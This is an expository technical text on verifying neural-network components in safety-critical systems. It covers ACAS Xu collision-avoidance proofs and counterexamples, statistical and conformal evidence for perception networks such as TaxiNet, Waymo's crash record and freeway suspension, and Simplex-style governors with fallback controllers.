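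The single network was also 50 times slower than the table, too slow for old hardware that might have to handle 30 intruders at once. The researchers divided the states by the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation, then trained a small network of about 11,000 parameters for each of the 45 combinations. Only one network runs for any given state, which made this design slightly faster than the table.

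In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near-collision was 1.451 in 10,000 with the final networks and 1.472 in 10,000 with the table. On this evidence the networks are about as safe as the table. But Julian and colleagues note that simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and that nobody had yet used neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics. The designers avoided the cost of certifying new hardware, but the networks themselves would need to be certified.

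### A proof about safe advice

Jeannin and colleagues studied the table for vertical advice in the crewed version. The table divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, too many to verify directly together with the aircraft's motion. So for each advisory, they worked out where the intruder can be without risk of a near-collision, then compared these safe regions with the table.

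Take an advisory to climb at a rate of at least $c$, and an intruder that approaches head-on in level flight. The ownship is already climbing at rate $v$, which is less than $c$. The pilot must accelerate upwards by at least $a$ until the climb rate reaches $c$. The lowest path that complies with the advisory has height

$$h_n(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{until the climb rate reaches } c \\ ct - \dfrac{(c-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

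If the intruder starts at horizontal distance $r$ and relative height $h$, and the distance closes at speed $r_v$, the advisory is safe when

$$\text{for all } t \ge 0:\quad |r - r_v t| > 500 \ \text{ or } \ h < h_n(t) - 100$$

Under this condition, the intruder is more than 100 feet below whenever the aircraft are close horizontally. A pilot who climbs faster than the advisory requires will be even higher, so the condition covers every way of complying.

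The researchers proved this with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine separate decisions with continuous motion. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) condenses the basic theorem into one line:

$$(\text{init} \land L) \rightarrow [((\text{advisory};\,?L \,\cup\, \text{skip});\ \text{acceleration};\ \text{motion})^*]\ \text{no collision}$$

Here $L$ means that the intruder is in the safe region for the current advisory. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star means the steps inside can repeat any number of times. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test $L$ or keeps the old one. The pilot then chooses any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move. If $L$ holds at the start, no near-collision ever happens.

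Jeannin and colleagues extended the proof to cover pilots who react late, advisories that the system later corrects, and encounters in three dimensions. They still assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extended the work to encounters in which the pilots of both aircraft make their own decisions.

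### Where the table disagrees with the proof

The theorem does not involve the table, so it can apply to any source of advice. To compare the table with the theorem, the researchers derived an equivalent condition that a program can evaluate without considering every moment $t$. They then checked the advice for all 648 billion combinations of values in the table, which took 480 processor cores about eight days.

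One disagreement is simple enough to check by hand. The aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 200 feet per second, so they will pass each other in 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second, while the ownship is climbing at 33. If neither changes course, the ownship will climb 660 feet and the intruder will descend 500, so they will pass 560 feet apart. But the table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the ownship will climb only about 70 feet more, and the intruder will pass about 30 feet overhead unless the system changes its advice in time.

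Jeannin and colleagues counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed their condition and another advisory would have passed. They found about 15 billion counterexamples, roughly 8 percent of the states they checked for this condition. Many were harmless in practice because the system would issue stronger advice later. When they also accepted any advisory that a later one could still correct, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on how quickly and strongly pilots respond. That is at most 0.14 percent of the states in the table. Some of the remaining counterexamples may also be harmless, because the conditions are cautious.

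The researchers passed their findings to the ACAS X developers, who had independently found the "do not climb" fault through simulation and were already correcting it.

The researchers proved the theorem about safe regions, but they describe the comparison with the table as a thorough test and "not a verification", because it covers only the stored states. In flight, the system estimates scores for states between the stored ones, and nobody had checked those estimates. The researchers also assumed that the system knows the exact position and speed of both aircraft.

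### Checking the networks one decision at a time

*Reluplex* (2017), the paper behind the verifier, used the ACAS Xu networks as its main case study. The networks it examined have 300 hidden units each, and in these the lowest score marks the best advisory. One of its ten properties is that if the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the ownship, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols:

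$$\left.\begin{aligned} &v_{\text{int}} \ge 960,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980 \\ &\rho \in [1500,\,1800] \\ &|\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.1 \end{aligned}\right\} \Rightarrow\ \text{score}(\text{clear}) > \min_a\, \text{score}(a)$$

The distance $\rho$ is in feet and the speeds are in feet per second. The angle $\theta$ is the direction of the intruder, and $\psi$ is the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's. Both angles are in radians, so a $\psi$ of about 3.14 means the aircraft are flying in opposite directions.

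Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applies, in a total of 28,156 seconds, or about 11 minutes per network. Properties that covered more situations took much longer. Reluplex needed 50 hours to prove that one network gives no alert when the intruder is far enough away, and it did not finish checking whether another network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues ran in 2026, three tools needed at most about two minutes for each ACAS Xu problem, partly because of better hardware.

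Reluplex also found an input for which a network's output did not match the table, confirming a discrepancy that had appeared in simulations. The researchers planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed for 35 networks, but the researchers decided that it was too strict because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice.

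### Collisions once the aircraft move

Each of these properties concerns a single decision. In a real encounter, the network runs in a loop with the moving aircraft. If $s_t$ is the state of both aircraft after $t$ seconds, $N$ is the network and $F$ describes how the aircraft move, then

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, N(s_t))$$

Closed-loop safety means this sequence never reaches a collision from any permitted starting state. It depends on both $N$ and $F$, but the Reluplex properties do not involve $F$.

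In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove closed-loop safety. They made assumptions that favoured the system: the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

They worked backwards from near-collisions. For each group of collision states, their program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and checked whether the network would have given the advice that led there. It repeated this until no earlier state was possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. In the second case, the program had found a complete path from a safe distance to a near-collision.

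The researchers rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the network, to keep the number of possible inputs finite. They write that a system with such rounding "behaves like a large lookup table", so they could run the network on every possible rounded input without analysing its weights.

The program usually found a collision path within a minute. The researchers replayed such paths on the original networks, without rounding, and the near-collisions still happened. In one encounter, a faster intruder was coming up from behind and the ownship was already moving clear of its path, but the network ordered a turn back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, when the angle to the intruder jumped from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. Both values describe the same direction, but they are very different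 inputs to the network.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. But they found a near-collision with the original networks at 964 feet per second.

Ordinary simulation would have missed most of this. The researchers simulated batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the same number as in the original evaluation of the networks. Each batch contained about 17 near-collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 near-collisions per batch, so most batches contained none.

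These networks come from an early prototype, so the result does not apply to later versions of ACAS Xu. It also does not prove that replacing the table caused the faults, because Bak and Tran did not test the table in the same encounters.

### How a network can pass every check and still collide

The head-on property shows how little a component property may guarantee. It applies when the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and each is flying at 960 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the ownship's heading by 3 degrees per second, which moves it only about 20 feet to the side in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises. The property is a sensible check that the network responds to an obvious threat, but it covers only situations in which advice to turn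 comes too late.

A longer list of properties could cover earlier moments and still leave gaps. The ten properties cover only selected ranges of distance, direction and speed, and the tail-chase collision passes through states where none of them requires the right turn. A network can also give reasonable advice at each moment and still fail, for example by advising a left turn for a few seconds and then a right turn.

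To prove closed-loop safety by checking single decisions, engineers need an invariant, which is a set of states that contains no collisions and that the aircraft never leave as long as each advisory is acceptable. They can then check the network's decisions one at a time. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved such a result for vertical advisories, and the Reluplex paper suggested combining their method with Reluplex.

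### Keeping part of the table

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a hybrid of the network and the table to address these problems. Before flight, engineers divide the possible encounters into zones and keep the parts of the table that cover zones where the network's advice could differ from the table's and endanger the aircraft. In flight, a simple checking program works out which zone the aircraft are in, then uses the table in those zones and the network elsewhere.

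Pagetti (2023) presents the same architecture and reports that the networks alone reduce memory use from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes. The hybrid needs more memory because it also stores parts of the table. To stay under the 120-megabyte limit, it could keep at most about 6 percent of a 2-gigabyte table. The design therefore works only if engineers can show that the network is acceptable almost everywhere.

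With a table to compare against, engineers at least know what to prove about the network. The ACAS Xu table uses the scores of the nearest stored state, so its advice is constant within a small cell around that state. A verifier can check that the network gives the same advice as the table throughout the cell. There are 120 million cells, and at one second each a single computer would need almost four years, but many computers could share the work.

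A network that matches the table perfectly also has the table's faults. If the table's advice leads to a near-collision, as in the "do not climb" example, the network's advice will too.

### Carrying the proof over to a network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, skip the table and compare a network directly with the theorem of Jeannin and colleagues. The theorem provides an invariant and a rule for which advisories are acceptable in each state. They therefore have to prove only that

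$$\text{for all } s:\quad \text{Invariant}(s) \Rightarrow \text{Acceptable}(s, N(s))$$

This statement concerns one decision, so the verifier does not need to simulate motion. If it holds, the earlier proof guarantees that the network never causes a near-collision, however long the encounter lasts.

The formula contains squared terms because an accelerating aircraft follows a curve, but standard verifiers accept only linear conditions. It also has many "and" and "or" clauses, and separating them in a simple way could produce up to 39 trillion problems for the verifier. Teuber and colleagues reduced this to about 19,000 by grouping cases that share the same inputs. They replaced the curves with linear approximations and checked any apparent counterexample against the exact formula.

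They tested eight networks that give vertical advice, one for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict". They considered only intruders in level flight and left out cases in which a network's own advice is "clear of conflict". The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe under these conditions, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. The tool listed every region of counterexamples for each of them, between 5,259 and 49,428 per network, in about four to five and a half hours per network. In one counterexample, the network advises a climb and then a descent, and a near-collision follows six seconds later.

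The two safe results do not hold when the intruder can climb or descend. A partial search of such encounters found counterexamples for these networks as well.

### Why this case favours networks

For both the table and the networks, much of the difficulty lay in describing how aircraft move and proving which advice is safe. Once Jeannin and colleagues had done that, they could check each table entry with simple arithmetic, but their result did not cover states between the stored ones. Teuber and colleagues needed specialised tools to check the networks. Their two successful proofs cover every value in the stated ranges, but a narrower set of encounters than the table check does. The two groups studied different versions of the system, so their computing times are weak evidence of which form is easier to verify.

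The table has a clearer advantage when engineers need to correct a fault, because they can change an entry without affecting advice in distant states. When Julian and colleagues removed connections from a network, its advice changed at scattered points across the whole range of encounters. After any retraining, engineers would have to repeat every proof about the network.

Collision avoidance also suits neural network verification unusually well. Each small network has only five inputs, all physical quantities with known ranges, and the aircraft's motion follows simple equations. For each of 120 million points, the table held an answer that engineers had already accepted, so they could train the networks on the table and compare the networks with it afterwards.

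Few functions have such a table, and those that do may not need a network. The inspection robot's stopping rule could serve as a perfect reference for a stopping network, but the rule is already small and fast enough to use directly. ACAS Xu was an exception because its table was too big for the aircraft's computers. The robot does need a network to recognise people, but nobody can compile a table of the right answers for every possible image.

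## Evidence for neural networks when no property can be written

To verify the network that recognises people in the robot's camera images, an engineer would need a property such as this one:

$$\text{for all images } x:\quad \text{a person is present in } x \ \Rightarrow\ \text{the network reports a person}$$

No tool can evaluate the condition on the left, despite the precise-looking notation, because nobody can define it in terms of pixels. If an engineer had such a definition, the robot could use it instead of the network.

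Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements concern objects, positions and time, rather than pixels. To translate "stop for a person 1.4 metres ahead" into a property of the network, engineers would have to describe every image the camera could produce in that situation. The description would have to cover any clothing, posture and lighting, as well as people half hidden behind a pipe and dirt on the lens.

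Some researchers avoid this problem by training a second network to generate images from a position and a few other numbers. A verifier can then analyse the two networks together, and the property can refer to the position. The image generators in VNN-COMP 2026 work this way. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tests a related method on aircraft taxiing and on a car's emergency braking, and describes the braking problem as open. Any such proof depends on how well the generated images match real ones, so if the generator cannot produce images of people crouching, the proof does not cover them.

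Proofs of local robustness don't need such a definition, but they cover almost none of the inputs the robot will see. Engineers therefore have to rely mainly on statistical evidence.

### How many trials without a failure

Suppose that a network fails in each trial with probability $p$, and that the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To support a failure rate below $p$ with 95 percent confidence, $n$ has to be large enough to make this chance at most 5 percent:

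$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials. Showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand robots running day and night.

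The 95 percent is how often the test rejects a network that fails at exactly the rate $p$. Such a network still passes one time in 20, so a company that tests 20 of them should expect to approve one.

The calculation also relies on assumptions that are easy to break. A robot that watches one person for ten seconds at 30 images a second collects 300 images. If the network misses that person because of a grey coat against a grey wall, it will probably miss them in all 300, so the whole encounter should count as one trial.

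The trials must also represent the conditions of use. If only 300 of the 30,000 trials took place in poor light, a perfect result supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for that mixture of conditions, but only below 1 in 100 for poor light. Rueß (2022) writes in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* that current safety engineering covers only deterministic systems in well-defined settings, usually with a human operator as the last resort. A busy plant is not such a setting, and last month's trials may not represent next month's conditions.

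Finally, the network must stay the same. Retraining changes its weights, and the new version can fail on images that the old one got right, so strictly the count returns to zero. Developers can save time by running the new version on stored images, but these are not a fair test if developers also used them to train that version or to choose between candidates. Stored images also show only what the camera recorded while the old version was in use. If the new version makes the robot take a different path, the camera will record different images.

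### Margins of error from conformal prediction

These trials produce one failure rate for the whole network. Conformal prediction instead adds a margin of error to each output. It uses only the outputs, so it works for a network of any size.

Take a network that estimates the distance $d$ to a person. Engineers collect $n$ images that played no part in training, measure the true distances and sort the network's errors from smallest to largest. To get a margin that holds with probability $1-\alpha$, they take the error at position

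$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 images and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.4 metres, the guarantee for the next image is

$$\Pr\big(|d - \hat{d}\,| \le 0.4\big) \ge 0.9$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the network's estimate. The reason is simple. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. The robot can then stop whenever the estimate is below 2.4 metres instead of 2.

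For a network that chooses between labels, conformal prediction produces a set of labels, such as "person or pillar", and a robot can stop if the set includes "person". *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies this method to a network that sorts simulated taxiway images into 15 combinations of position and heading.

The 90 percent is an average over all conditions. If four fifths of the images come from the day shift, the margin could hold for 98 percent of the day images and only 58 percent of the night images, and the guarantee would still be true. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses part of this problem by letting the margin depend on the state of the system, but engineers still need enough images for each state.

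Conformal prediction, like testing, needs more data as the required reliability rises. For a margin that holds 99.99 percent of the time, engineers need at least 9,999 images, because with fewer, $k$ would be larger than $n$. The guarantee also covers only one new image, whereas a robot on patrol processes thousands. If the lighting changes, the new images no longer come from the same source and the guarantee no longer holds.

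### Steering an aircraft by camera

People can often specify what a whole machine should do even when nobody can specify what its network should do with pixels. In Boeing's experimental taxiing system, for example, a camera on the wing photographs the ground ahead, and a network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A controller then steers the aircraft. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft should always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

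Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used looser limits in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, beyond which it leaves the taxiway, and within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted its mistakes, rather than analysing its 24 layers. They divided positions into five bands and headings into three, with "straight" covering anything within about 12 degrees of the centreline's direction. The table gives the results for headings.

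| Actual heading | Images | Reported as straight | Reported as left | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

TaxiNet's heading estimate was correct for 70 percent of the images and its position estimate for 62 percent. The bands make the network look somewhat less accurate than it is. For example, an estimate of 13 degrees counts as wrong when the true angle is 11, because the two angles fall in different bands.

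The researchers then built a model that runs in steps. At each step, it draws the network's report at random according to the measured frequencies, the controller reacts to the report, and the aircraft moves. The model has few states, so the probabilistic model checker PRISM can calculate the chance of breaking either limit. The calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

The first two steps are short enough to work out from the published probabilities. The aircraft starts on the centreline and points straight ahead. The controller should do nothing, but if the network reports a left heading, it will usually steer right to compensate. Adding up all the combinations of reports gives a 26.6 percent chance of an unnecessary right turn. In the model, the aircraft is then to the right of the centreline and heading right. A second right turn would take it past 35 degrees. This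 happens mainly if the network reports a central position (33.9 percent) and a left heading (10.7 percent), and its total probability is 3.7 percent. The chance of exceeding 35 degrees within two steps is therefore

$$0.266 \times 0.037 \approx 0.01$$

or about 1 percent. A real aircraft turns more gradually than this, so the figure is more useful for showing how errors combine than as a prediction.

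The model treats errors at successive steps as independent, but whatever confuses the network in one image, such as a shadow, is likely to be in the next image too. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that the calculation also assumes that the images are representative and that conditions stay the same.

TaxiNet never reported a left heading as right in 2,101 images, so the model gives this mistake a probability of zero. But by the rule for failure-free trials, the data rule out only rates above about 3 in 2,101, or 0.14 percent. The researchers calculated confidence intervals with another tool, but it could not handle more than four steps within two hours, and even then they had to leave out the mistakes that never occurred in the data. In the one case where they could compare, including those mistakes made very little difference.

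### Bright and dark

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network reported the right heading for 91.25 percent of the bright images but only 53.87 percent of the dark ones. They calculated the chance that the aircraft would break either limit within 40 steps. The aircraft had at least a 90 percent chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, and they assumed the worst case for the remaining 10 percent.

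| Lighting | Worst-case chance of breaking a limit |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure comes from the earlier method, which ignores lighting. It is about ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the correct figure for darkness. It describes a flight in which the lighting changes at random from one step to the next, which never happens in practice.

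Watson and colleagues warn that readers should take the probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the model is so simplified. The comparison between bright and dark is more reliable and could justify using the system only in good light.

The researchers proved that if the chance of an error is at most 1 percent in one bright stretch of 20 steps, given a suitable start, it is at most $1-0.99^k$ over $k$ stretches. This limit rises to 63 percent over 100 stretches, though the true risk may be lower.

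Engineers can also assume the worst about the network's errors instead of assigning probabilities to them. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) takes ranges of error from the measured performance of a taxiing network and checks whether any sequence of errors within them could push the aircraft more than 10 metres off centre. The original controller failed, but others with different settings passed. A controller that reacted too strongly to its estimated position also failed, because it overcorrected when the estimate was wrong. Adjusting the controller may be a practical remedy, since it is much easier than removing the network's errors. The method does not assume that successive errors are independent, but an error outside the assumed range invalidates the result.

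### Driverless cars as one network or several parts

The TaxiNet calculations were possible because the network passes two meaningful numbers to a separate controller. Some driverless cars have a similar modular design, in which a perception component produces a list of objects and a separate component selects the car's actions. In an end-to-end design, one large network turns camera images into steering and braking commands, so there is no list to inspect.

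Supporters of end-to-end driving can argue that a list of objects discards useful information, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder. Zheng and colleagues favour separate components but acknowledge that information can be lost at each boundary between them. Supporters can also argue that passengers care about crashes rather than internal lists, and that operators can measure a large fleet's crash rate directly, without defining a person in pixels.

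Zheng and colleagues would instead keep the decisions separate from perception, so that engineers can prove properties of them. For this to work, the perception component has to output more than a label such as "pedestrian". It should also output how certain the label is, how long it is valid and under what conditions it is reliable, and it should be able to output "unknown". Since these outputs can still be wrong, a modular car also needs statistical evidence.

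### What 271 million miles show

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has published the most extensive operational evidence. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a person at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a difference of 55 crashes. It also reports 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, a difference of 357. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, puts the difference for all crashes with injuries at 841, with larger gaps for pedestrians and cyclists, but advises some caution about the method.

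These figures imply that Waymo had about three serious-injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. Luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. If Waymo's true average over this distance were more than about eight, the chance of three or fewer crashes would be less than 5 percent.

The human figure is an estimate, however, and its quality matters more than chance does. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal article about the first 56.7 million miles, makes such an estimate from police reports and the distances people drive, matching vehicle type, road type and location. The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that companies must file with the federal government. The two sources record crashes differently, which is a bigger problem for minor crashes than for serious ones.

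An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar result. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Hughes (2026) is more sceptical in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objecting that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

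This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer serious crashes than people would have had on the same streets. It is weaker evidence about very rare events. If human drivers had a certain kind of crash once in 100 million miles, Waymo would need to drive 300 million miles without one to show a lower rate, which is more than it had driven. The record also combines many versions of the software, so it does not measure the safety of the current version. Crash rates describe the whole car, so they cannot show whether a modular or an end-to-end design is safer.

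### The freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) describes a separate incident in which a car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

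This was hard to foresee from the crash statistics. An edition of Waymo's data page with data through December 2025 used human benchmarks for surface streets, so it offered no comparison for freeways. A car that drives into a closure without hitting anything adds nothing to a crash count, though it may endanger the people working there. A good average can hide poor performance in one situation, as it did with TaxiNet in the dark.

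Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective steps, but Waymo's cars entered construction zones again. A correction changes the system, so it needs its own evidence, and months of driving elsewhere provide very little evidence about construction zones. The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its correction works.

The suspension does not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways, because people also drive into construction zones and the DMV's order does not compare the rates. It also does not show that a modular design would have prevented the incidents. Engineers could easily write and verify the rule "never enter a lane that perception marks as closed", but the rule would not help if perception failed to detect the closure.

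A modular design would let engineers find the cause. If the car's log contained the report "lane closed", the fault would lie in the decision component, and they could fix the rule and prove the new version correct. Without that report, they would know to work on perception. Developers can train an end-to-end network to produce similar reports alongside its steering commands, but that wouldn't guarantee that the steering depends on the reports.

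Most designers cannot collect operational evidence on Waymo's scale. An inspection robot that meets 50 people a day would need 600 days to complete 30,000 encounters, and retraining its network would restart the count. The plant can avoid most of this work by fitting the robot with a laser scanner that makes it stop for any nearby object.

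## Keeping an unverified component from causing harm

The laser scanner limits the harm when the network misses a person, but it does not improve the network's ability to recognise people. Engineers can protect a system from other unverified components similarly. They remove any direct connection between the component and the motors, put a checkable program in between, add a simple controller that can take over, and run the trusted parts on separate hardware.

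### A governor between the network and the motors

According to *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, developers should not connect a machine-learning classifier directly to anything that moves. A governor between the two could limit the whole robot, such as by capping its speed, or keep one learned component's output within a safe range.

A governor has an easier job than the component it checks, because it only has to decide whether the next command is acceptable, not find a good route through the plant. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates this with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list through a verified interface, which prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any items. A short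 program then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

A motor command such as "drive forward at 2 metres per second" is not right or wrong in itself, so nobody can check it directly. Sha's solution is to check whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command.

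### How much room the robot needs

Take a faster version of the inspection robot, with a top speed of 2 metres per second. After a decision to stop, 0.25 seconds pass before the brakes act. They then slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. From speed $v$, the robot needs a stopping distance of

$$d(v) = 0.25\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 2}$$

At top speed, the robot travels 0.5 metres during the reaction time and 1.0 metre while braking, or 1.5 metres in all. The governor decides only every 0.1 seconds, and the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between decisions. The governor must therefore refuse any motion command when the nearest obstacle ahead is less than 1.7 metres away.

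Without the extra 0.2 metres, the governor could brake too late. If its limit were 1.5 metres and it measured a clearance of 1.55, it would let the robot continue. By the next decision the clearance would be 1.35 metres, and the robot would hit the obstacle at about 0.8 metres per second even with full braking.

This governor is safe but crude, since the robot could never get close enough to a gauge to photograph it. A better one would take the commanded speed into account and accept it only if

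$$0.1\,v + d(v) \le \text{clearance}$$

With 1.2 metres of clearance, a robot that is standing still could then set off at up to 1.6 metres per second.

Both versions assume a stationary obstacle. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers about 2 metres in the 1.35 seconds the robot needs to stop from top speed, which raises the required clearance to about 3.7 metres. A wet floor that halves the braking would also add a metre. An assessor can dispute any of these numbers, and engineers can easily prove that the program applies them correctly, because it is a few lines of arithmetic.

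### Handing over while recovery is still possible

A governor that refuses a command has to send the motors something else. The robot can brake, but many systems need a fallback controller, a simple and trusted one that can keep the system safe by itself. Sha calls this combination the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by Sha and describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

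The important part of the design is the rule for switching. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe from then on. At each decision, the governor predicts where the complex controller's command could take the system:

$$\text{accept the command} \iff \text{every state it could lead to before the next decision lies in } R$$

Otherwise the fallback controller takes over. In the stopping example, braking is the fallback, and $R$ contains every combination of speed and clearance in which the clearance is at least $d(v)$. The limit of 1.7 metres follows from the rule. If the governor switched only after the system had left $R$, it would be too late for the fallback to help.

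The rule doesn't check whether the command is a good one. Sha argues that the governor should always reject a command that might lead to instability and accept any other. The network can therefore drive the robot to the wrong room, but not into a wall as long as $R$ is correct. The quality of the fallback also limits what the network may do. With better brakes, $R$ would be larger and the network could drive faster in narrow corridors.

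Engineers used versions of this idea long before they put neural networks in robots. Sha points out that aviation authorities certify autopilots to the strictest level for flight software, Level A, but can certify the more complex guidance system that steers the autopilot only to Level C. The combination still has to meet Level A. The unverified component can also be a person, such as a patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery. The patient may press it too often, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

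Sha's example of such a design in flight is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software developed for this aircraft. Its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older Boeing 747, which engineers had relied on for more than 25 years and understood well. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable. The 777 shows that engineers can build and fly this architecture, but because neither controller is a neural network, it provides no evidence about how often a learned controller would need the fallback or whether the handover would work as well.

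A fallback is also harder to find for some machines than for others. A ground robot is usually safe when it stands still, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. Rueß notes that current autopilots rely on a human operator as the ultimate fallback, which does not work for an aircraft without a pilot. Braking may be a problem even for the inspection robot if it stops in a radioactive area and cannot start again.

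### Separate hardware

A proof of the governor's program assumes that the program runs and does so on time. Sha lists three properties that engineers need to verify in a Simplex design. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple component or the switching software (protection). The simple component must run within its time limits (timeliness). It must also work correctly despite every fault the engineers have decided to guard against (fault tolerance).

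If the governor and the network share a computer, the first two properties depend on the operating system, and a crash would stop both programs. Sha's group therefore proposed putting the trusted part on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task, and generating the circuit design from a verified description. The trusted part then needs no operating system.

*The System-Level Simplex Architecture* (2009) applies this approach to a cardiac pacemaker and to a standard control exercise, balancing an upside-down pendulum. In the pendulum tests, the design withstood faults deliberately introduced into the software controller and the operating system.

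Separate hardware adds a delay, because the second unit has to detect the failure and take over. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* describes a prototype that detects the failure of one unit, activates a fallback on another and restores the controller's stored values within five milliseconds. A robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel 1 centimetre in that time. However, the prototype's controller stored only 256 bits, and a fallback that needed a map of the plant would have far more to restore.

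### A correct governor with a false reading

Suppose the robot has all of these defences: the network cannot reach the motors, engineers have proved the governor correct, the brakes work, and the governor runs on its own chip. But the clearance reading comes from the same network that recognises people in the camera images.

The robot is moving at 2 metres per second when someone in a grey coat steps out 1 metre ahead of it, against a grey wall. The network misses the person and reports the distance to the wall, 6 metres. The governor accepts the command to continue because 6 is greater than 1.7. Half a second later the robot hits the person at full speed. The governor behaved as its proof guarantees, because the proof covers only the reported clearance.

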